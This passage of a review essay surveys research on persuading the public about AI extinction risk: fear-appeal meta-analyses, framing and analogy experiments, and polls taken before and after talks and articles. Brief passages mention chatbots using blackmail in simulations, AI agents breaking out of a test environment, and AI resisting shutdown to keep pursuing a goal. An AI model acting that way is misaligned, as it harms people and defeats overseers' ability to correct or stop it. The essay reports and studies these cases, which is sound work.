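Suppose readers' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the persuasiveness of equally frightening articles by different writers has a standard deviation of 0.2. With one article per tone and 300 readers for each, the measured gap between tones would typically be off by about 0.12 points because of differences between readers, and by about 0.28 because of differences between articles, however many people read them. Using ten articles per tone, with the same 300 readers shared among them, would reduce the error from articles to 0.09.

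The hopeful article differed in information as well as tone, and news of progress against a danger is a reason to think it less likely. To isolate the effect of tone, Roniger would have needed articles that reported the same dangers and remedies in different tones.

### Threat and remedy

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to make people act. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises an influential theory of how such messages work, the extended parallel process model. In this model, people's response depends on perceived threat and perceived efficacy. Threat combines how bad they think the outcome would be with how likely they think it is to happen to them. Efficacy combines their belief that the recommended action works (response efficacy) with their belief that they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

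People who feel threatened but able to do something about it try to control the danger, for example by seeking information or getting vaccinated. Those who feel threatened but helpless try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, downplaying the danger or rejecting the message.

If this is right, the extinction argument has a problem. Extinction could hardly be a worse outcome, but a newcomer can't protect herself from it as she could from tetanus. The best available remedies are laws and treaties, and she may doubt both that they would work and that she could help bring them about.

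### Whether fear without a remedy backfires

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 samples, with 27,372 people in total. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one or with none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The table gives the main results in standard deviations (*d*), where a positive number means people moved towards what the message recommended.

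| Kind of message | Samples | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without one | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | 21 | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

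An effect of 0.29 means that the average person who saw the more frightening message was more favourable to its advice than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages without a remedy were about half as effective as messages with one, but still worked on average. These results support the theory's claim that a remedy helps, but contradict the stronger claim that fear backfires without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no category of message that backfired, and no support for the predictions they drew from terror management theory about messages that mention death.

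The effects varied far more than chance would produce, and an average can hide individual failures. In one experiment on bulimia, the effect was +1.40 when the message encouraged people to think they could seek help and −0.60 when it discouraged that belief. Each comparison involved only 22 people, so the negative result could be due to chance.

Raising fear from moderate to high produced no detectable gain. The interval includes both a useful gain and a real loss, so a writer can't rely on this result to choose between a worrying article and a terrifying one.

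Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined separately the effects of telling people that a remedy works and telling them that they can carry it out. Their analysis covered 158 comparisons of intentions or behaviour, with 19,736 people. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they said that the remedy works and 0.18 when they did not say whether it works. Telling people that they could carry it out had no detectable additional effect, but only one of the 84 manuscripts varied that assurance independently, so it may matter more than the analysis suggests. Across 17 comparisons, even messages that cast doubt on the remedy had a positive average effect of 0.23.

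This agrees with Roniger's finding that belief that regulation works helped the hopeful article. A writer on AI risk probably does more good by explaining how a safety law would prevent an accident than by assuring readers that writing to a representative is easy.

The evidence comes mostly from health campaigns, which account for 80% of the comparisons in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis. In the 11 comparisons on environmental or social problems, the average effect was only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for similar topics, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. These topics are closer to AI risk than cancer screening is, because one person's action seldom makes much difference to the outcome. The overall average of about 0.3 may therefore overstate the effect of an article about AI.

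Some researchers reject even the modest case for fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Kok and colleagues revived the dispute by arguing that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, and drew many replies. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Bigsby and Albarracín cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Peters and colleagues that looked only at behaviour and found an effect of 0.11 across eight comparisons, which could easily have been due to chance.

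### Stressing progress or danger

People are fairly consistently more supportive of AI after reading articles that present it as a benefit rather than a danger. In a nationally representative survey experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as "Pandora's box". The survey asked about developing, funding and banning AI. Some participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs, but the pictures made no difference.

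*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* reports two preregistered German experiments on AI as a source of scientific information. In one, 862 people read a news-style article, and a version stressing progress increased trust in AI compared with one stressing risk. In the other, 868 different people talked to a chatbot, and the progress framing improved their opinions indirectly, by reducing fear.

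Comparing a favourable article with an alarming one can't show which of them changed people's minds without a control group like Roniger's. Support for AI is also separate from belief in catastrophe, since someone can want more funding for medical AI and still fear a system that escapes human control.

### Whether more detail raises worry

A frightening article usually has more detail as well as a darker tone. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an experiment by the website Clearer Thinking that tested the effect of detail alone. In October 2025, researchers recruited 403 Americans and showed them 16 possible problems with AI in random order. One group of 200 read a one-sentence definition of each problem. The other 203 read the same definitions followed by longer descriptions with examples. Everyone rated their concern about each problem from 0 to 4.

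People who read the full descriptions were on average 0.14 points more concerned, but the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that more detail does not meaningfully increase concern, and suggests that people may already have had stable views or been too worried for their concern to rise much. About 74% said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI.

The study is too small to support such a strong conclusion. A quarter of participants had average ratings of 2 or below and half were below 2.63, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.9. The 95% confidence interval would then run from roughly −0.04 to +0.32. That range includes zero, but it also includes 0.28, the number of points by which extinction headlines raised ratings on a scale of the same length in the first Zurich experiment.

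Some of the longer descriptions also contained reasons to worry less. The one on biased systems included the point that human prejudice may be harder to detect and fix, and the one on AI suffering opened with the caveat that AIs are not conscious as far as anyone knows. These details could have offset more alarming ones elsewhere in the list.

The description of superintelligence came closest to a first encounter with the extinction argument. Its short definition said only that an AI far beyond human ability might shape civilisation in harmful ways. The full version described a superintelligence whose goal was to make as much money as possible. It might take over every resource on the planet, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it, because being stopped would mean making less money. The passage ended with the possible extinction of all life on Earth.

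Superintelligence ranked thirteenth of the 16 problems for concern, but Travis M. does not report whether people who read this argument were more worried about it than people who read the definition. The average across all 16 problems would not reveal such a difference, because a half-point rise for superintelligence alone would raise the average by only 0.03.

The kind of detail may matter more than the amount. In the 1,794-person experiment on stories about victims of AI, stories about one identifiable person raised slightly more concern than statistics on the scale of the harm. Participants also rated the stories about one person as more vivid, which seemed to explain the difference.

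### From worry to action

Roniger's risk ratings measured belief, and Clearer Thinking measured worry. Roniger's questions about regulation and a pause measured support for policies. Her questions about seeking information or starting a conversation came closest to measuring action, but people answered them by predicting what they would do over the next six months. Neither experiment recorded whether anyone acted, and neither report describes a later survey of the same people.

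Research on vaccination has a similar gap. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals often improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour. That study compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

Most of the wider research is also short-term. Of the 244 samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues report the timing, researchers measured the outcome on the same day in 194 and more than two weeks later in only 27. Those 27 showed positive effects, averaging 0.35 for messages that mentioned death and 0.46 for the others, so the influence of a fear appeal can last beyond the first day. But they came from different studies than the same-day samples, with different messages and audiences, so they can't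 show how much of an initial effect lasted.

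## Analogies and comparisons

Writers on AI risk often explain the danger by comparing it with something familiar. The best-known comparison comes from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Prominent researchers and company heads signed the statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

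### Why some people disagreed with the 2023 statement

According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. To learn why people disagreed, the researchers showed the statement to a new sample. In this sample, 31.2% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their written explanations by theme. The group that disagreed contained about 330 people, since two respondents made up 0.6% of it. Some gave more than one reason.

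| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not sentient, clever or independent enough to do harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

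About 11% of everyone in the new sample put other priorities first. Many of them named climate change, which the statement does not mention. Among people who disagreed, 43.3% of the younger ones gave this kind of reason, compared with 27.8% of the older ones.

Several of the other reasons concern premises of the extinction argument. One person said they couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably, and another had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, which hadn't happened 39 years later. Rethink Priorities found it striking that many people treated the weakness of current AI as enough reason not to worry now. That conclusion also depends on there being time to prepare once AI becomes dangerous. These answers date from 2023, and the weakness of current systems is a poorer reason for calm now that AI agents have broken out of a test environment and attacked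 another company.

### Whether the comparison invited the objection

People who read that AI belongs alongside nuclear war may start comparing the two, and many commenters did so explicitly. One thought AI was "not nuclear war bad", and another found the comparison "a little extreme". Rethink Priorities suggests that comparisons with other major threats might provoke a backlash, either because people care a great deal about those threats or because they find the comparison hard to believe.

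The comments about climate change weaken this explanation, because the people who made them chose that comparison themselves. The words "global priority" could have prompted them to rank AI against other problems even if nuclear war had not been mentioned. People who reject the comparison with nuclear war may also still take the risk seriously, since someone can think AI is much less dangerous than nuclear war and still want the government to regulate it.

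The comparison may also have persuaded some people by making clear that the signatories mean deaths on a vast scale, not job losses. "Alongside" is also vague, so one reader may take it to mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, and another only that AI belongs somewhere on the list, which is much easier to accept. The 59% who agreed probably included both kinds of reader.

Rethink Priorities acknowledges that its data can't show whether the comparison lowered agreement, since everyone read the same sentence. An experiment with four versions of the sentence could test this. Half the participants would read a version that mentions pandemics and nuclear war, and half would read one that doesn't. Within each half, some would read that reducing the risk should be "a global priority" and the rest only that governments should work to reduce it. If the comparison provokes the objection, agreement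 should be lower in both versions that include it. If the word "priority" does, agreement should be lower in both versions that use it.

Researchers would need about 1,480 people who read the comparison and as many who did not to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 59% with the comparison to 64% without it. They should also ask everyone how likely an AI catastrophe is and which policies they support. Otherwise, a comparison that annoyed people but made them more worried would look like a failure.

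### Pandora's box and the modest power of metaphor

Comparing AI to Pandora's box implies that nobody will be able to undo what AI developers release. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a text that used this comparison led to lower support for AI than a text about social progress. The metaphor may have contributed little to this difference, because the Pandora's box text was hostile to AI and the social progress text was favourable. A third text making the same criticisms in literal language would have separated the effect of the metaphor from the effect of the hostility. The pictures in the experiment had no effect by themselves, but the effect of the text depended on which picture went with it.

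Some people already think of AI in terms of social progress or Pandora's box. Respondents brought up both themselves in a national survey that Brewer, a communication researcher at the University of Delaware, helped to analyse. Researchers have also asked people for their own metaphors for AI, as in *From tools to thieves* (2025), but the answers show how people see AI, not what would change their minds.

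Experiments on other topics suggest that a metaphor alone does little to persuade people. *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) cites several meta-analyses in which metaphors were slightly more persuasive than literal language on average. The results varied a good deal, and in some studies metaphors made a text less persuasive.

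Their own three experiments tested 1,240 people in total, using an invented opinion article about sending United Nations troops to a war between two fictional countries. Some participants read that the region could be "trapped" in war, a familiar metaphor. Others read "entangled", a fresher metaphor, and the rest read "involved". In a 310-word article, the fresher metaphors made people think better of the writing, and those who did were more favourable to the policy. This did not happen with a 159-word version, where the metaphors seemed to work by making the text more enjoyable.

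In a 2011 experiment, the metaphor used to describe crime had a limited effect on people's policy preferences. According to *AI is Like…*, a LawAI review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, participants recommended more policing and punishment when a text described crime as a "beast", and put more emphasis on public-health measures when it described crime as a "virus". Most people who read the "virus" version still preferred policing and punishment, though by a smaller majority. If AI metaphors work the same way, a new one could shift some opinions without reversing what most people want.

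### Describing AI as if it were human

Extinction arguments often describe AI in human terms, as something that wants, plans or deceives. Critics object to such language for reasons mostly unrelated to extinction. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that human terms can make users trust AI too much and distract from the companies responsible.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human-like language changes what people think of it. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited 900 Americans without a background in computing and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. In the main experiment, 718 people each read a packet of neutral articles, seven or eight pages long, about either chatbots or recommendation systems. Half the packets used human-like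 language, such as the statement that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them".

The researchers analysed the results using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if the wording matters than if it doesn't. When they combined the data for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The outcomes included fear of losing control of AI and how much people blamed AI for harm. The wording could still have small effects, or larger ones after months of exposure, but replacing every "thinks" with "processes" is unlikely to calm or alarm a reader in one sitting.

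The content of the articles mattered more. A separate group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet containing a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of danger, and a report on chatbots that used blackmail in simulations. Afterwards they judged AI's effect on society much more negatively (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37).

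The result about society is more reliable than the one about testing, because participants answered the same question about society both times. The testing questions changed from how far testing can eliminate flaws or prevent hacking to how far it can prevent misuse or unexpected outcomes. Participants may have been less confident in testing when answering the second set even if they had read nothing.

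A similar change in the questions may have hidden an effect on fear of losing control. After people read the Doomsday packet, their average agreement with statements about losing control fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07. But the later statements were more extreme, and one was that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Among people who read the neutral articles, agreement fell more, by 0.29 to 0.75. The Doomsday group ended up more inclined than these readers to think that humans could lose control, although its own before-and-after comparison was inconclusive.

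The Doomsday packet also included the claim that AI may soon rival "the immense power of nuclear weapons". Everyone who read the packet saw that sentence, so its separate effect is unknown.

Describing AI in human terms may have more influence on people who know little about it. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose advice put people in hospital. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error"; in the other, it was a tool that had generated a bad recommendation. Students rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100. The AI's average rating was 49.9 with the agent wording and 49.1 with the tool wording. The company's averages were 72.1 and 69.3.

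Among students with little experience of AI, however, the agent version increased the blame they assigned to the AI. The researchers had predicted this, but the evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.032) and comes from a small sample. This result might help explain why Hou and colleagues found so little effect, since 74% of their participants used AI at least occasionally.

### Telling people that AI is not conscious

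The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to talk about social problems, wanted people to worry less about an AI takeover and more about bias. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that it "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In focus groups and interviews, this addition seemed to reassure people who had expected AI to take over, and they began to talk about AI as a technology humans can control.

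This test differs from changing "thinks" to "processes" because it gives people an explicit claim about what AI is. But the claim doesn't answer the extinction argument well, since that argument doesn't depend on consciousness. A chess program can beat every human without being aware of the game, and a system could likewise pursue a harmful goal without being conscious. The definition is useful against the idea that AI will become conscious and hate people. If it removes someone's fear of a takeover, that person either held this idea or has accepted an irrelevant reassurance.

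The focus groups also give weak evidence on whether talk of present harms distracts people from extinction, which the Zurich experiments on headlines left open. When participants heard examples of biased AI in policing, child welfare and health care, the conversation moved from AI as an existential threat to preventing harm. But there were only 36 participants, and people in a focus group tend to discuss whatever the organisers have just shown them. Their fear of a takeover may have returned afterwards.

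FrameWorks Institute recruited 7,867 American adults for its survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, so many of the answers predate widespread use of ChatGPT. Participants read one short message or none. The table shows how two metaphors changed average scores compared with reading no message.

| Message | Belief measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75% (could be chance) |
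| AI echoes the interests of powerful people | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −3.99% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57% (borderline) |

The first two messages both contain the word "echo", so the second's larger effect probably comes more from what it adds about power than from the metaphor. FrameWorks also tested 32 messages on several outcomes each, with roughly 220 people per message. Some differences of this size would appear by chance, and FrameWorks doesn't report correcting for the number of tests.

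The FrameWorks Institute's later guide, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), advises against metaphors implying that AI "thinks", "decides" or "knows" on its own. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that avoiding those words makes little immediate difference.

### Which catastrophe analogies researchers have tested

Most of this research concerns bias, blame or general support for AI. No published experiment appears to have compared an analogy for AI catastrophe with a literal version of the same warning.

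| Comparison | Evidence from audiences |
|---|---|
| Pandemics and nuclear war | Polls on the whole 2023 statement, with no version that omits the comparison |
| Nuclear weapons | One sentence in the Doomsday packet, mixed with other material |
| Pandora's box | A comparison with a favourable text, measuring support for AI and not belief in catastrophe |
| A more intelligent species | The AI Impacts poll, where the argument had a middling effect on about 45 readers |
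| An arms race | None; scholars have only argued over it |

A writer mostly has to choose between these analogies by their accuracy. In LawAI's review, Maas lists 55 analogies for AI and warns that each can hide an important feature of the technology or imply one that it lacks. He thinks an analogy is seldom simply wrong, but it can suit one purpose and not another.

### Nuclear weapons

AI is comparable to nuclear weapons in the possible scale of the harm. Both also come from science that can have peaceful and military uses, and rival states may feel unable to give either up. In both cases, some scientists warned of the danger before it existed. The physicist Leó Szilárd, for example, tried to persuade colleagues to keep nuclear fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb.

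The main flaw in comparing AI to nuclear weapons is that the danger comes from a different source. A nuclear weapon has no goals and destroys a city only if people launch it or make a mistake. The extinction argument is mostly about AI systems that act against the wishes of the people who built them. A newcomer who pictures a bomb may think the problem is keeping AI away from terrorists and dictators, and miss the possibility that nobody can control it.

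Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works and collects further differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology, and private companies lead its development. It consists largely of software, which inspectors can't count as they count warheads. There is also no agreement about its risks like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. A newcomer to the extinction argument has to be convinced by reasoning, without the kind of demonstration that people in 1946 had already seen.

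The nuclear analogy suggests inspections and limits on who can have the technology. Many proposals are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Others would control advanced computer chips as governments control enriched uranium. Chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, so they are easier to track than software. But they aren't radioactive, so hidden chips are harder to detect than hidden uranium. A thief can also copy a trained model, which isn't possible with uranium.

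Hatz thinks the analogy is still useful despite these differences, because failed attempts at control are instructive too. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. One lesson for AI is that rivals are unlikely to accept a treaty that makes the current leader's advantage permanent. Another is that governments seriously discussed giving up control of a decisive weapon, which makes equally ambitious proposals for AI seem less absurd.

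### A more intelligent species

Humans control the future of gorillas because humans are more capable, not because they are stronger or hate gorillas. People have destroyed much of the gorillas' habitat while farming, mining and building roads. Comparing AI to a more intelligent species conveys this part of the extinction argument better than comparing it to a bomb, because it shows how an AI system could do enormous harm without malice and why humans might be unable to bargain with it or fight back.

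The species analogy is a less reliable guide to where an AI's goals come from. Evolution gave animals drives to survive, reproduce and compete for territory, whereas developers train AI systems and can test, change and delete them. Gorillas had no such influence over early humans. A speaker who claims that AI will seek power needs a separate argument, for example that a system with almost any goal will do better if nobody switches it off. The word "species" also implies that AI systems would share an interest opposed to humanity's, but different systems could have conflicting goals.

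Comparing AI to a new species makes the danger look too small in some respects. A new species takes generations to spread, but a company can run thousands of copies of an AI system as soon as it has enough computers, and all of them can start with the same skills. A listener who imagines a slow evolutionary takeover may overestimate how much time people would have to react.

The most obvious policy is not to build AI more capable than humans until someone can show that it is safe. But picturing AI as more capable than humans can also lead people to other conclusions. Maas's list of analogies includes AI as an alien, which emphasises deception and incomprehensible behaviour, and AI as humanity's evolutionary successor, which raises the question of what humans owe it. Some people might conclude that humanity should welcome a successor.

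### An arms race

The arms race analogy is more about the people building AI than about AI itself. It correctly conveys that companies and countries may take risks they dislike because they fear falling behind. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In that model, spending more on safety can increase overall risk because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

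Most of the scholars Hatz reviews reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI is not a single kind of weapon, though they accept that there could be an arms race in military AI. Another problem with the term is that a race normally has a winner. If the first company to build a very powerful system can't control it, that company loses along with everyone else.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose two rivals can each develop AI carefully or race. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −4 to each. There is no risk of catastrophe if both are careful, but there is a fixed chance of one if either races. A rival that races always beats one that is careful; otherwise, each is equally likely to win. The table gives the average result for one rival.

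| What the two sides do | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, its rival is careful | 0.75 | 0 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.40 |
| It is careful, its rival races | −0.20 | −0.80 |

At 5%, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both end up worse off than if they had been careful. They need an agreement that someone can enforce. At 20%, racing against a careful rival no longer pays, so each side mainly needs to be sure that the other will hold back. In both columns, though, a side that expects its rival to race should race too. (This could change if a second racer made a catastrophe more likely.)

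The metaphor can therefore support either hurrying or negotiating, depending on how likely a catastrophe is and whether the rival can be trusted. Critics worry that most people will think first of hurrying. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) cites Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that talk of a race emphasises speed at the expense of safety and ethics. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on an audience. The closest evidence comes from Engagious's dial tests, where most of the conservative men who worried about China favoured a binding international agreement, which is the better outcome for both sides in either column of the table.

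## Newcomers and AI researchers, before and after hearing the case

Newcomers usually come across an analogy or a frightening sentence within a talk, article or video that makes the whole case for AI risk. Several researchers have polled people before and after they heard such a case. Members of the public raised their estimates of the risk noticeably, while experts hardly changed theirs. The difference may come from what each group already knew, how firmly its members held their views, or how the researchers found them.

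### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He summarised the argument in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One was that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Soares could answer each objection, so the event resembled the two-sided messages that O'Keefe found slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones.

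*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, covers a public event that about 180 people attended. Of these, 89 completed matching polls before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

| Measure | Before | After |
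|---|---|---|
| Median p(doom) | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean p(doom), using the middle of each range | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| "Very" or "completely" confident in that estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |

The median makes the change look larger than it was, because it can only move from one range to the next. The mean rose by about six percentage points. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

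The people who moved were mostly those who had heard least about the subject.

| Heard or read about the argument before | People | Raised p(doom) | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only one other person had heard nothing at all, so at most 16 of the 89 were hearing the arguments for the first time or close to it. The drop among experts comes from two people. The averages also follow a less regular pattern than the shares. Nine people who had heard a little moved up, by about 20 points each. About 12 people with moderate knowledge moved up, and they must have moved by roughly 25 points or more each to produce an average of +10. People with moderate knowledge changed their minds less often,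 but those who did moved at least as far.

Newcomers also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the audience as a whole.

### What else could have moved the answers

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of them already agreed before Soares spoke that AI extinction risk should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares compare this with 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters and about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. The change in the audience's answers can still be real, but it is limited evidence of how other people would respond, since those who expected nonsense would have stayed at home. Another 40 people answered the first poll but not the second, so the matched sample excludes anyone who left because they were unimpressed.

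Demand effects are a bigger threat to the result. People answered a question, listened for an hour to Soares, who wanted a higher answer, and then saw the same question again. Soares also co-authored the book and the survey, and he leads an organisation that campaigns on the question. The poll was anonymous, which helps, but people could still have raised their answers out of politeness. People without a settled opinion may also be the easiest to nudge, so demand effects could produce some of the gap between newcomers and experts.

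Kestin and Soares report likelihood ratios as well as p-values. All nine newcomers who moved went up. A fair coin would land heads nine times in a row about once in 512 tries, so they give a ratio of 512 to 1. They compare chance with whichever hypothesis best fits the results, which makes the ratio as large as possible. The ratio is evidence only against chance, so it would be the same if the nine had gone up out of politeness rather than because they were persuaded.

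They also found that people who raised their p(doom) tended to become more confident, and took this as a sign of real changes in belief. This is weak evidence, since a charismatic speaker could raise both p(doom) and confidence without giving good reasons.

Regression toward the mean probably explains little. When researchers pick people because of an extreme answer, part of that answer is usually luck, and the same people tend to give a more ordinary one next time. Nobody picked the Harvard audience by its first answers. Those who had clicked too low would drift up and those who had clicked too high would drift down, which can't produce 29 rises against six falls. It could explain the gap between newcomers and experts if newcomers had started much lower, but Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and the first estimate. (With 15 newcomers, they could have missed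 a moderate one.)

The timing of the familiarity question is more worrying, because Kestin and Soares asked it only in the second poll, after the talk. Someone shaken by the talk might decide that they had known only "a little" beforehand, while someone who learned nothing new might decide that they had known "a great deal". Both would be reporting the talk's effect as prior knowledge, and such answers alone would create a gap between newcomers and experts. Kestin and Soares could easily have asked the question in the first poll instead.

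### Single articles and videos

A paid panel avoids part of the selection problem because its members don't choose the subject. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, used one in December 2022. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each, with American and Dutch participants recruited through Prolific. Each group read one news article or watched one video, such as a CNN item on Stephen Hawking's warning.

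The Observatory measured awareness with an open question that asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, from most to least probable. It counted a person's awareness as increased if they added AI to the list afterwards or moved it up. On average, 40% did so, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the item. The mean probability people gave to extinction by AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and it rose more after videos than after articles.

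The list is a good way to find out what people think of unprompted. In December 2022, about 7% of participants named AI before seeing anything, and in April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, about 12% did. The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but 12.3 is 178% *of* 6.9, so the growth was 78%. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a later survey of 300 people, which used the same question and accepted "robots" or "computers" as an answer. That 24% is far below the 63% who told Politico's pollsters in September 2026 that the risk was at least moderate, but those pollsters had named the threat. The Prolific panel also isn't representative of the US public. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory summary warned that its members are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump.

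The list is a poor test of persuasion. Someone who has just watched Hawking warn about AI, and is then asked what might end humanity, will remember AI whether or not the warning convinced them. The scoring also missed shifts away from AI, because people who moved it down the list were counted as "no effect", along with those who left it in place. In the main AI Impacts poll, 20% of participants raised their p(doom) and 15% lowered it. Under the Observatory's scoring, only the 20% would have been counted as affected.

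The rise in the mean from 13.5% to 20.3% avoids this flaw because the mean also reflects answers that fell. But every participant saw something alarming, so there was no control group to show how much the mean would have changed without it.

### Trust in the outlet

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven items and 350 Americans, again 50 per item, and asked whether they trusted the outlet.

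| Item | Awareness increased | Rise in mean p(doom) | Rise in concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| Time, by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in each of the other four outlets in the table, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox groups. The Observatory suggests that reputable outlets are more effective. The results for awareness and concern fit that pattern, but the results for p(doom) do not, since the Fox video raised it as much as The Economist did. The seventh item, also from Time but by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, raised p(doom) by only about four points, one of the smallest increases, although the item with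 the largest increase was also from Time.

The outlets differed in author, argument and length, and some items featured famous people or professors, so only experiments that vary the source and keep the text the same can isolate the effect of trust. With two groups of 50, a gap of 22 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 41 points.

In the CNN group and both Fox groups, the mean rose but the median hardly did, so a few people must have raised their estimates a lot. The Observatory thinks these may have been the viewers who trusted Fox. It could check this by comparing viewers of the same video who trust the channel with those who distrust it, which would test its theory better than comparing channels.

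### Asking people whether they changed

Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family. Each spent about three minutes reading one of four explanations. One listed worried experts, one explained why an AI might pursue goals its makers never intended, one compared humanity to an eight-year-old hiring someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and one told a story in which people gradually lose control. Afterwards, 79% said the reading had made them more concerned, and 21% chose "much more concerned".

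That is a far larger share than the Observatory found with its one-sided scoring, and nearly four times the share who raised their p(doom) in the AI Impacts poll. The main reason is probably that Wilson asked people only how the reading had affected them, not how concerned they had been before.

In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) show in experiments that people asked how their attitude changed often report their current attitude instead. For example, a participant who has been worried about AI since 2023 might choose "more concerned" because it is the closest option to saying that they are worried. When Graham and Coppock let people state their current opinion first, they exaggerated the change much less. Barari et al. (2025) describe the same habit in politics, where supporters of Donald Trump may say that his indictments made them more supportive when they mean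 that they support him despite the indictments.

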